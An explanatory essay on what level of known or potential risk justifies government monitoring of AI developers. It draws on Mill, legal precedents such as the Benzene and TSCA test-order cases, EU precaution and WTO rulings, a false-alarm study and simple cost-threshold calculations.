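# When Government Monitoring of AI Is Justified: Known Risk, Potential Risk and the Threshold Between Them

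## What does it mean to tie monitoring to a known or potential risk?

A government monitors a technology by collecting information about it through registration, reporting, testing or inspection. Governments already do this for many technologies that can hurt people. Drug companies report side effects, airlines report near misses, and inspectors visit nuclear plants. For several years, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether governments should monitor artificial intelligence in the same way. A common answer is that governments may monitor AI developers, and make them follow safe practices, once someone has identified a known or potential risk. Almost anyone can agree with this, because it doesn't specify what counts as a potential risk or how much evidence it takes to identify one.

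The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products, so the same model may summarise contracts for a law firm and answer a student's chemistry questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train these models using software that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit a very large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common figure in policy is 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations.

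### The argument and its critics

Written out, the case for monitoring has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The state may limit liberty in order to prevent serious harm to others.
2. The technology poses a known or potential risk of such harm.
3. Its makers will not reliably control that risk if nobody watches them.
4. Monitoring would help to control the risk, at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore the state may monitor the technology.

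Few people reject premise 1 outright. Its classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that only harm to others, or the probability of harm, can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. For example, whoever wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, and nobody expects the state to step in. Mill also warns that governments abuse preventive powers more easily than the power to punish, since an official can describe almost any free act as making some crime easier. This warning applies to monitoring because it is a preventive power.

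Much of the disagreement is over premise 2, the claim that a risk exists. One camp wants the risk to be specific before government acts. A 2020 White House memorandum favoured rules for "specific and identifiable risks" and told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossible standard. The memorandum is quoted in *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), by a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) sets similarly strict conditions for rules that target a technology by its technical features. Under its test, ordinary law must be demonstrably impractical for the job, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms.

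The opposing camp thinks this requires too much too soon. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, whether or not anyone had found those capabilities, because many of the precautions they proposed have to come before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks to public safety, as they defined them, but wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might.

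Premise 3, that developers will not control the risk without monitoring, rests more on their incentives than on a record of failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that harm from AI often falls on third parties, so the developer does not bear all of it, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Developers also know things about their training data and internal tests that outsiders do not. However, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. There is little evidence yet on how well such voluntary measures work, so premise 3 is plausible but unproved.

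Some critics of premise 4 doubt that the burden of monitoring is acceptable, because reporting takes staff time and can expose trade secrets or private data. Others think that monitoring alone would not help enough. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all, in which case they could watch a danger grow and do little about it. Premise 4 also has to show how monitoring prevents harm, because premise 1 lets the state limit liberty for that purpose and collecting information does not prevent harm by itself. For example, a regulator has to order a fix, or a company has to behave better because it knows that it must report.

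The conclusion covers only monitoring. The popular version of the argument also includes enforcing safe practices under the same condition, and that addition needs a separate defence.

### Risk, and the evidence for it

Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of the event (smoking) and the probability of the event. The cause is better called a hazard, which is something that could cause harm, however likely that harm is. A risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. For example, bleach under the sink is a hazard in any house, but the risk is greater in a house with a toddler.

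A risk is known when past harm or a well-established cause has shown that it exists. A risk is potential when specific evidence or reasoning points to it, but nobody has established its likelihood or size. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws on a similar division: risks that people can quantify, uncertainties they can name but not measure, and "unknown unknowns" they cannot name. Trouwborst's *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* discusses a related distinction in international law, between preventive and precautionary reasoning. The precautionary principle, roughly, lets states act before the science is certain.

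Evidence for a risk comes in four grades, which a household heater can illustrate. The strongest is harm that has occurred, such as fires that this model of heater has started in several homes. The second is a hazard demonstrated in tests, as when a technician tips the heater over and it scorches the carpet, though no customer has had a fire. The third is a hazard inferred from trends or analogy. Nobody has tested the new heater, but each year's model runs hotter than the last, and it has the same switch as a kettle that caught fire. The weakest is an unspecified possibility, such as the feeling that a heater this new must have something wrong with it.

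A risk is known if the harm has already occurred, and usually potential if the evidence comes from tests or inference, although the border is not clean. If the heater scorches the carpet every time it falls, the cause is well established, but how often heaters fall is still an open question. An unspecified possibility is not a potential risk and cannot support premise 2, because nobody has offered specific evidence or reasoning for it. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a particular fear is reasonably inferred from trends or is just an unspecified possibility presented with a detailed story.

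The size of a risk and the strength of the evidence for it are separate questions, but people confuse them. They may conclude that a disaster is unlikely because the evidence for it is thin, or stop asking about the evidence because the disaster would kill thousands. The harm from AI-generated scams, for example, is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues point out that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

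Biological weapons are a harder case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to quantify the risk that AI helps someone cause a catastrophe. Its definition, borrowed from recent California and New York laws, is a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. For each representative scenario, the analyst estimates the expected harm without AI and the harm AI would add, then links the added harm to measurable signs such as capability test scores. For biology, the evidence was too thin to support any numerical minimum, but that does not mean the risk is small.

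Multiplying likelihood by severity can hide this difference. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 10 deaths and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. But if the first probability comes from decades of accident records and the second is an expert's guess, a government has much more to learn by investigating the second. Weak evidence can therefore be a reason to monitor something, even though it is a reason not to ban it.

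### From watching to forbidding

The NAIAC working group lists tools a government might use on AI, including registration, disclosure, inspection, binding standards, licences, approval before sale and outright bans. These fall roughly into three steps of increasing force: monitoring, which collects information; enforcement of safe practices, which requires developers to take precautions and penalises those who do not; and restriction, which delays, limits or forbids the development, release or use of a technology. More force does not make a tool fit the problem better. The working group gives the example of a tax on energy-intensive computing, which would suit a concern about pollution but could backfire if the concern were inaccurate AI, because finding and fixing errors may take more computing.

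Mill considered the same choice on a smaller scale with poisons, which people buy for useful purposes and occasionally for murder. He accepted warning labels, because no buyer could want to be unaware that a drug is poisonous. He also accepted requiring sellers to record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This hardly hinders honest buyers and makes it much harder to misuse poison undetected. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always make poison expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get. He thought a ban would be right only if people bought poison solely for murder.

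Each step might need its own threshold, meaning the level of risk, or of evidence for it, at which the government may use that power, because a mistake does more harm at some steps than at others. If a danger turns out to be imaginary, a demand for test results will have taken some of a company's staff time and perhaps some of its secrecy, while a ban will have hurt everyone who would have benefited from the product. In *Public health: ethical issues* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics arranged the state's options as a ladder, with each higher rung needing a stronger justification. The council added that doing nothing is also a decision. On its *policy process and practice* page, it says that a government that intervenes without robust evidence should set up a programme to gather some.

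The ladder's lowest rung is to do nothing or simply monitor the situation. This does not carry over neatly to AI, because monitoring AI can involve forcing developers to report information, whereas a health ministry can follow obesity statistics without compelling anyone. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed something close to the health ministry's approach, in which governments would track published research and test systems already on the market, with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting requirements that cover the development process. Both proposals are forms of monitoring, but requiring a company to disclose its internal work needs a stronger justification than examining the products it sells.

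Not everyone agrees that governments should start with light measures and escalate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit them instead of managing them. A campaign for AI "red lines" asks for the same treatment of certain AI risks, though the thresholds proposed so far are mostly qualitative.

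A law also has to turn its threshold into something an official can check. It does so with a trigger, a measurable fact such as training compute or revenue that determines whom the law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls the trigger itself a "threshold", acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while a legal line is sharp. A model just under the line may be practically as dangerous as one just over it.

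Whom the government monitors also matters. Mill's register recorded buyers, whereas proposals for AI mostly concern developers, including what they train, what their tests show and what precautions they take. Monitoring developers involves a fairly small number of companies and leaves private conversations alone. Monitoring users means finding out what people ask a model to do, which is far more intrusive and affects vastly more people. Governments can learn a good deal without it by testing products. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups, an evaluation that Whittlestone and Clark hold up as a model.

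Barnett gives a reason why monitoring developers may not always be enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, but the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. As long as no catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments can monitor only training. Once one exists, they would also have to monitor use, even on small clusters, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

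### Why timing matters

The underlying problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, governments could still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Hardly anyone in 1900 could have described what traffic would do to cities, for example, and by the time everyone could, people had built their cities around driving. AI policy faces a similar "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and leaving people unprotected while evidence comes in.

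Whittlestone and Clark cite Collingridge and propose monitoring as a remedy for ignorance about a technology in its early stages. They point out that the AI systems that surprised governments relied on technologies that had been in development for well over a decade, and that anyone measuring progress could have seen them coming. Steady measurement would let officials intervene earlier and with lighter measures than regulation. Without it, Whittlestone and Clark expected unpleasant surprises followed by hurried, uninformed laws.

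That is a good argument about knowledge, but it doesn't address the later loss of control. Barnett lists ways this loss could happen. AI chips may spread to places that governments cannot track. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year, so a limit on large training runs becomes less effective over time. Someone may also release a dangerous model, after which no one can get all the copies back. Barnett considers the last two almost impossible to reverse, and doubts that anyone will be able to identify the point of no return in advance.

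Collingridge thought societies should do more than monitor a technology, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring and a continual search for errors. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, so that they would not depend on any single one, and to favour decisions they could correct later. Barnett's proposal for AI is somewhat similar. Governments would now secure the means to restrain AI development, including knowledge of where the chips are, and decide later whether to restrain it. Barnett expects the cost of securing those means to be relatively small.

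## How much evidence of danger have regulators of other technologies needed?

### Boilers, medicines and spliced genes

In 1816 a boiler exploded on the American steamboat *Washington* and killed 12 people. Accidents like this became common as steamboats spread. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in 1830, killing between 30 and 60 people, Congress asked the Treasury to find out why boilers exploded, and the Treasury helped pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. But Congress did not require owners to have their boilers inspected until July 1838, three weeks after the *Pulaski* exploded off North Carolina and killed about 128 people.

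The 1838 Act required regular inspections but did not tell inspectors how to test a boiler or how much pressure it had to withstand. In 1844 the boilers of the *Lucy Walker* exploded and killed more than 100 people, and by 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had counted over 2,500 deaths from steamboat explosions. In 1852, at least 36 years after the first boiler explosion on an American river, Congress passed another law, which required pressure tests, set a maximum working pressure and made engineers and pilots hold licences.

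American drug law changed much faster, after a single product. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company did not test the mixture for safety, and no federal law required it to. The mixture killed more than 100 people in fifteen states. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

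Scientists and the US government took precautions with recombinant DNA before it had caused any known harm. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, often into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to work out precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories with NIH money had to submit their experiments to a local review committee and use stricter safeguards for those thought to be more dangerous. The guidelines also banned a few kinds of experiment.

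The NIH loosened these rules from 1978 onwards, as evidence came in. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. Others found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

Congress waited for actual harm, the strongest of the four grades of evidence, before it regulated boilers and medicines, while the NIH acted on a hazard inferred from analogy. Three famous cases can't establish that early precautions save lives and impose little burden. The NIH also had an easier task than most regulators, because the scientists had asked for rules, the agency could attach them to grants without a new law, and a few years of laboratory work could test the main fear.

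The sulfanilamide case supports the narrower point that a reporting requirement can help even if officials suspect nothing. Published studies had already described the toxicity of diethylene glycol, but the company said it had not known about it, and nobody had a duty to look for the evidence. A duty to report safety tests would require companies to do at least some testing.

### The Benzene case

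Courts have also had to decide when governments are allowed to act. The best-known American case concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted average concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below, but it reasoned that nobody had shown any dose of a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

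The Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion, which only part of the majority joined, that a safe workplace does not have to be free of all risk. Before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that workers faced a "significant risk" and that the new limit would reduce it.

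Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from taking a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. He left the agency to judge risks between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

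The risks in the two examples are closer than they look, because one is for a single drink of water and the other is for regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is roughly one in 8,000, only eight times smaller than the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. A numerical threshold means little unless it specifies the period and the population it covers. Any rule about the probability that an AI model causes a disaster would face the same difficulty, because the probability could be per query, per year or per model.

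Stevens's test also contains two separate probabilities. One is the worker's chance of dying, which can be significant even at one in a thousand. The other is the agency's confidence in that estimate. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist. It did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions that erred towards overprotecting workers where reputable scientists supported them. But it could not treat the lack of a proven safe dose as evidence of danger.

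Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty, when Congress had passed the law to protect them. Later events give his objection some weight. OSHA did the calculations and in 1987 issued the same limit of 1 part per million. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, almost a hundred times the level in Stevens's example. Workers had spent most of a decade under the old limit while the agency established this risk. On the other hand, OSHA had put the cost of compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 1978 it had not shown what benefit the spending would bring.

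Stevens suggested in the opinion that if OSHA set a limit of, for example, 5 parts per million, it could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than that. The agency could use the results to check the assumptions behind the limit, and would have grounds to lower it if it had been too lax. So OSHA could have required monitoring to gather more evidence even though the evidence it had did not justify a stricter limit.

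### Ordering tests on suspicion

Congress had already written this idea into the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Under section 6, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Under section 4, it could order manufacturers to test a chemical that "may present" such a risk, if existing data were insufficient and testing was needed to fill the gap. The manufacturers had to share the cost.

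In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the meaning of "may". The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, which factories used up entirely in making other products, so consumers never touched it. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Studies in animals suggested that the acid, or chemicals with a similar structure, could damage the liver, cause tumours and deform fetuses. The EPA ordered a 90-day toxicity study in animals, a study of effects during pregnancy and a study of how the body absorbs and processes the acid.

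The manufacturers argued that the EPA first had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and upheld the order. It held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical and that it was toxic enough, at that exposure, to present an unreasonable risk. When a House committee drafted the law, it reasoned that if the agency could already show that a chemical was dangerous, it ought to regulate the chemical, and further testing would be unnecessary.

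Much of the case was about gloves, because the EPA was concerned that the acid might reach workers' skin and the industry replied that workers wore gloves. The industry hired a consultant to survey glove use and submitted a study of how well two glove materials kept the acid out. The EPA criticised the methods of both studies. It had no record of any particular worker being splashed, but it pointed out that no federal rule required gloves and that hygiene varied between plants. The court accepted the EPA's inference from these working conditions that workers might be exposed. It also rejected the argument that only repeated exposure could matter, because a single dose of some chemicals may be enough to harm a fetus.

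This standard is low, but the agency still needs facts to meet it. Congress had ruled out testing on "mere conjecture or speculation", and the court required the EPA to identify the evidence behind its suspicion. A few months earlier, in *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had refused to let the agency order tests out of mere scientific curiosity. It nonetheless upheld a test order for a group of chemicals called fluoroalkenes. The EPA had too little evidence of toxicity and exposure to regulate them, but it had enough basis for concern to require testing.

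Test orders can also be expensive. In a case reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the EPA estimated that testing the chemical mesityl oxide would cost between $1.9 million and $2.8 million. Manufacturers made it in closed equipment, with very little opportunity for exposure. The court called the case close and sent it back to the agency to consider new evidence. A test order required only a low probability of harm, but the amount of exposure still mattered.

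Two later changes affect how far these cases apply today. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, the D.C. Circuit only had to find that "more than theoretical" was a reasonable reading of the statute, not the best one. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency that wanted to read a low threshold into a vague law today would have to persuade judges that the law contains it. Congress also made chemical testing easier to order. Since 2016, the EPA has been able to demand new data when it needs them to evaluate a chemical's risk, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous.

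### Precaution in Europe

European law has no such pair of thresholds. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out one starting point for every kind of precautionary action. Someone must have identified potentially harmful effects, and the most complete scientific evaluation possible must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. Whether to act is then a political judgement about how much risk a society will accept. The possible responses range from funding research or informing the public to a total ban.

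The Commission's document calls for measures in proportion to the danger. Measures should not aim at zero risk, and officials should look for less restrictive ways to get the same protection. They should also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing, and revise their measures as the science develops. They should not treat a lack of proof that a product causes harm as a reason to do nothing, and they should consider a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. The document is guidance and does not change the law. Its flexibility is a drawback, because two officials could follow it with the same evidence and choose very different measures.

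A legal challenge by the drug company Pfizer tested how little evidence the EU needed to ban a use of a product. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Pfizer's Belgian subsidiary was the only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Doctors also use antibiotics from the same family. In December 1998 the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin from feed. They feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. A Danish experiment had shown resistance passing between bacteria in the guts of rats. But nobody had shown that virginiamycin in feed had made a human infection untreatable, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health.

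The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002, in case T-13/99. According to the court's press release, which *Times Higher Education* printed as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the court understood risk as some probability of harm and rejected zero risk as a standard. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the two limits the court set. Governments do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" view of the risk, based on conjecture that science has not verified. Between those limits, the political institutions decide what probability of harm is too high. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion, as the Council did here, if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality.

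Under the Pfizer test, therefore, a government can ban a product because of a hazard demonstrated in tests, but not because of an unspecified possibility of harm, the weakest grade of evidence. A hazard inferred from trends or analogy could also be enough if the inference has scientific support, but the court did not have to decide that because the Council had experimental evidence.

Regulators may be allowed to act on a risk without being obliged to do so. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (2020) examines cases in which people accused the EU of doing too little. It finds that the Court has followed a "quantitative threshold approach" to regulations. The paper considers this approach legally sound but too narrow to capture what precaution means.

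### Hormones in beef

Trade law, by contrast, aims mainly to stop governments from inventing dangers to keep out foreign goods. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment.

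Europe lost in 1998, though the WTO's Appellate Body did not require much certainty. The first panel to hear the case had required a quantitative assessment that established some minimum degree of risk, but the Appellate Body rejected both requirements, as the European Commission emphasises in its communication. A government could use qualitative evidence and could sometimes rely on a respectable minority of scientists. But the evidence had to be rationally related to the measure, and a government could not count as a risk the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can't prove anything perfectly safe.

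The ban failed because Europe had studies showing that these hormones could cause cancer in general, but had not assessed the residues left in meat when farmers used the hormones as directed. One expert had estimated that such meat would give breast cancer to about one in every million women, but the Appellate Body gave this little weight because the expert had not studied the residues. Similarly, a general finding that AI can help with chemistry might be well supported and still be poor evidence for a rule about one particular use of AI.

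Article 5.7 of the same agreement allows a government to adopt a provisional measure on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. Europe did not rely on this article in the Hormones case because it intended its ban to be permanent. In 2003, it kept a permanent ban on one hormone and made the bans on the other five provisional.

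Article 5.7 requires governments that act early to investigate the risk, which seems sensible. Its weakness is that nobody can say when a provisional measure has to end. The European Commission holds that "provisional" refers to the state of the science and sets no deadline, although governments should not use tight budgets as an excuse for long delays. The five provisional hormone bans were still in force two decades later.

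### Does asking take less evidence than forbidding?

In the American chemical cases, regulators needed less evidence of danger to require testing or monitoring than to impose restrictions. Congress passed a statute that sets a lower threshold for ordering tests than for restricting chemicals, and Justice Stevens was willing to let OSHA monitor workers at exposure levels where it could not yet justify a limit.

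This matters for the common argument about AI, which sets the same condition for monitoring as for enforcing safe practices. In the Benzene case, OSHA was trying to enforce a safe practice. It wanted employers to keep the air cleaner, not to stop using benzene, and the Court still required it to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. An American regulator with evidence of only a "potential risk" might therefore be able to demand tests from a company but not tell it how to operate.

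The pattern does not hold across legal systems. Europe banned virginiamycin in feed on evidence that might not have let OSHA lower an exposure limit. Trade law does not clearly set a lower standard for information requirements either, since the SPS Agreement includes testing and inspection requirements among the measures that governments have to justify. Requiring less evidence to demand information is a reasonable principle, and some statutes follow it, but it is not a general rule of law.

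Prior approval is the largest exception. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to submit safety evidence for a new drug even if nobody has reason to suspect that drug is dangerous. European law requires the same for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the European Commission's guidance. Officials can shift that burden to the producer case by case, but not for all products at once.

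Prior approval looks like a severe restriction, and it rests on evidence about a category of products rather than the particular product under review. Enough medicines have hurt people to justify checking each new one, just as enough boilers had exploded by 1852 to justify testing boilers that had never leaked. Whether existing evidence justifies monitoring a new technology therefore depends on which category the technology belongs to. If frontier models count as one kind of product, evidence about one model can justify monitoring the next. If each model is its own case, the regulator has to gather new evidence for every release and will usually be late. None of the tests above settles which view is right for AI. The EPA's use of evidence about similar chemicals suggests a middle course, in which a regulator may reason from one product to another if it can explain what they have in common.

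### How often have regulators raised false alarms?

A low threshold of evidence is easier to defend if regulators seldom act on false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation, collected from the literature and interviews with experts. It classified only four as real false alarms and concluded that the fear of false alarms was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

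To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have taken measures to reduce a suspected risk, and later science must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. In a later account of the work, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 cases with the category given to each. Adding up the list gives these totals:

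| Category | Cases |
|---|---:|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |
| Total | 88 |

The four genuine cases are swine flu, saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths, and the evidence suggested that the vaccine had raised the risk. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that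 caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans. The FDA withheld new approvals for irradiated food for years because of health fears that later reviews did not support. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a blight to destroy much of the crop again.

Swine flu is the most instructive of these cases because the government had a milder option. One member of its vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others, who discussed the idea only during a break, thought distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill. They had some reason for concern, since in 1957 an epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone. Still, storing the vaccine while watching for new cases would have spared most of the people the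 programme injured.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this figure depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, and governments had regulated every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The definition also makes it harder for a case to count as a false alarm than not to, because it is harder to show that a substance doesn't cause cancer than to show that it does. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

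Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to check the record but argued that the researchers had labelled many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. They sometimes took a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a statistical association as proof of cause. By these criteria, a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that their categories involve judgement and that others might sort the cases differently, but they stand by the main finding.

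Even if the 88 cases were sorted perfectly, they would not show how often precautionary regulation is mistaken. That rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of precautionary measures, and nobody has counted the measures. Suppose governments had taken 1,000 of them, including the 88 on the list. If the other 912 were all justified, the four false alarms would make the rate 0.4%. If one in ten of the 912 was a mistake, the rate would be about 9.5%. The study's findings are equally consistent with both rates.

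The way the researchers chose their cases makes this worse. They searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and found most of their cases in a handful of books and articles critical of regulation. Acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming are all on the list because some critic had called them exaggerated. The search left out measures that nobody disputed, many of which were probably justified. It also left out mistakes that nobody noticed. If a rule keeps a harmless product off the market, there may be no users whose good health could show that it was harmless, and if an inventor gives up early, there is no case to study.

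The study supports the more limited claim that published complaints about needless regulation are a poor guide to which rules were really needless. It also provides very little evidence about monitoring. Hansen and Tickner did not count a decision to study a suspected risk further as regulation, so their false alarms would not include a case where an agency demanded data, found nothing and dropped the matter, even if companies had spent a lot on the tests.

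## How likely must a harm be before monitoring is worth its cost?

A government needs more than a count of false alarms to decide how many to accept. Smoke detectors go off over burnt toast far more often than over fires, and people keep them because a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed fire can kill. Whether a government should act on an uncertain danger likewise depends on the burden of acting, the size of the harm and how much of the danger the action would remove.

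### The break-even probability

Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L and has a probability p of happening. A measure costs C and removes a share r of that probability. The measure reduces the expected loss by p × r × L, so it pays for itself when

p > C / (rL).

In an invented example, an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. Monitoring costs $50 million and reduces the probability of disaster by a fifth, because officials sometimes spot a problem in time and have it fixed. Monitoring is then worth its cost if the probability of disaster without it is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. A ban costs $20 billion in lost benefits and reduces the probability by nine-tenths, so it is worth its cost above about 2.2%, or 1 in 45. At a probability of 1%, monitoring would prevent $2 billion of expected loss for $50 million, while the ban would prevent $9 billion for $20 billion.

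A government that already monitors should compare the ban with monitoring, not with doing nothing. The ban would reduce the probability of harm by a further 70% of its original value and cost a further $19.95 billion, so it is the better choice only if the original probability is above about 2.9%.

On these figures, monitoring needs less evidence than restriction because it is cheap and fairly effective. But if officials hardly ever act on the reports, r might be 0.1% instead of 20%. The threshold for monitoring would then be 5%, above the threshold for the ban.

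C should also include costs that are hard to put in money, such as lost privacy. The formula treats a $1 trillion loss as exactly a thousand times worse than a $1 billion loss, although most people would pay extra to avoid the larger one, as they do when they buy insurance. Accounting for that preference would lower both thresholds.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025) uses that figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

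*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure. Its ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at a probability of about 1%, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. But the calculation assumes that this spending removes the danger completely, and nobody knows how to do that. Both calculations show that a great deal of spending could be worthwhile if it worked, but not that monitoring or any other particular measure would work.

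### What a test result is worth

Monitoring can also help a government decide whether to use a stronger power. Suppose the invented figures for the disaster and the ban apply to a single new model, and that 1% of new models are dangerous. Suppose also that a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 990 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has an 80 in 1,070 chance of being dangerous, or about 7.5%. Of the 8,930 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 0.2%. The 1% probability before the test was too low to justify a ban, but a positive result raises it well above the 2.2% threshold.

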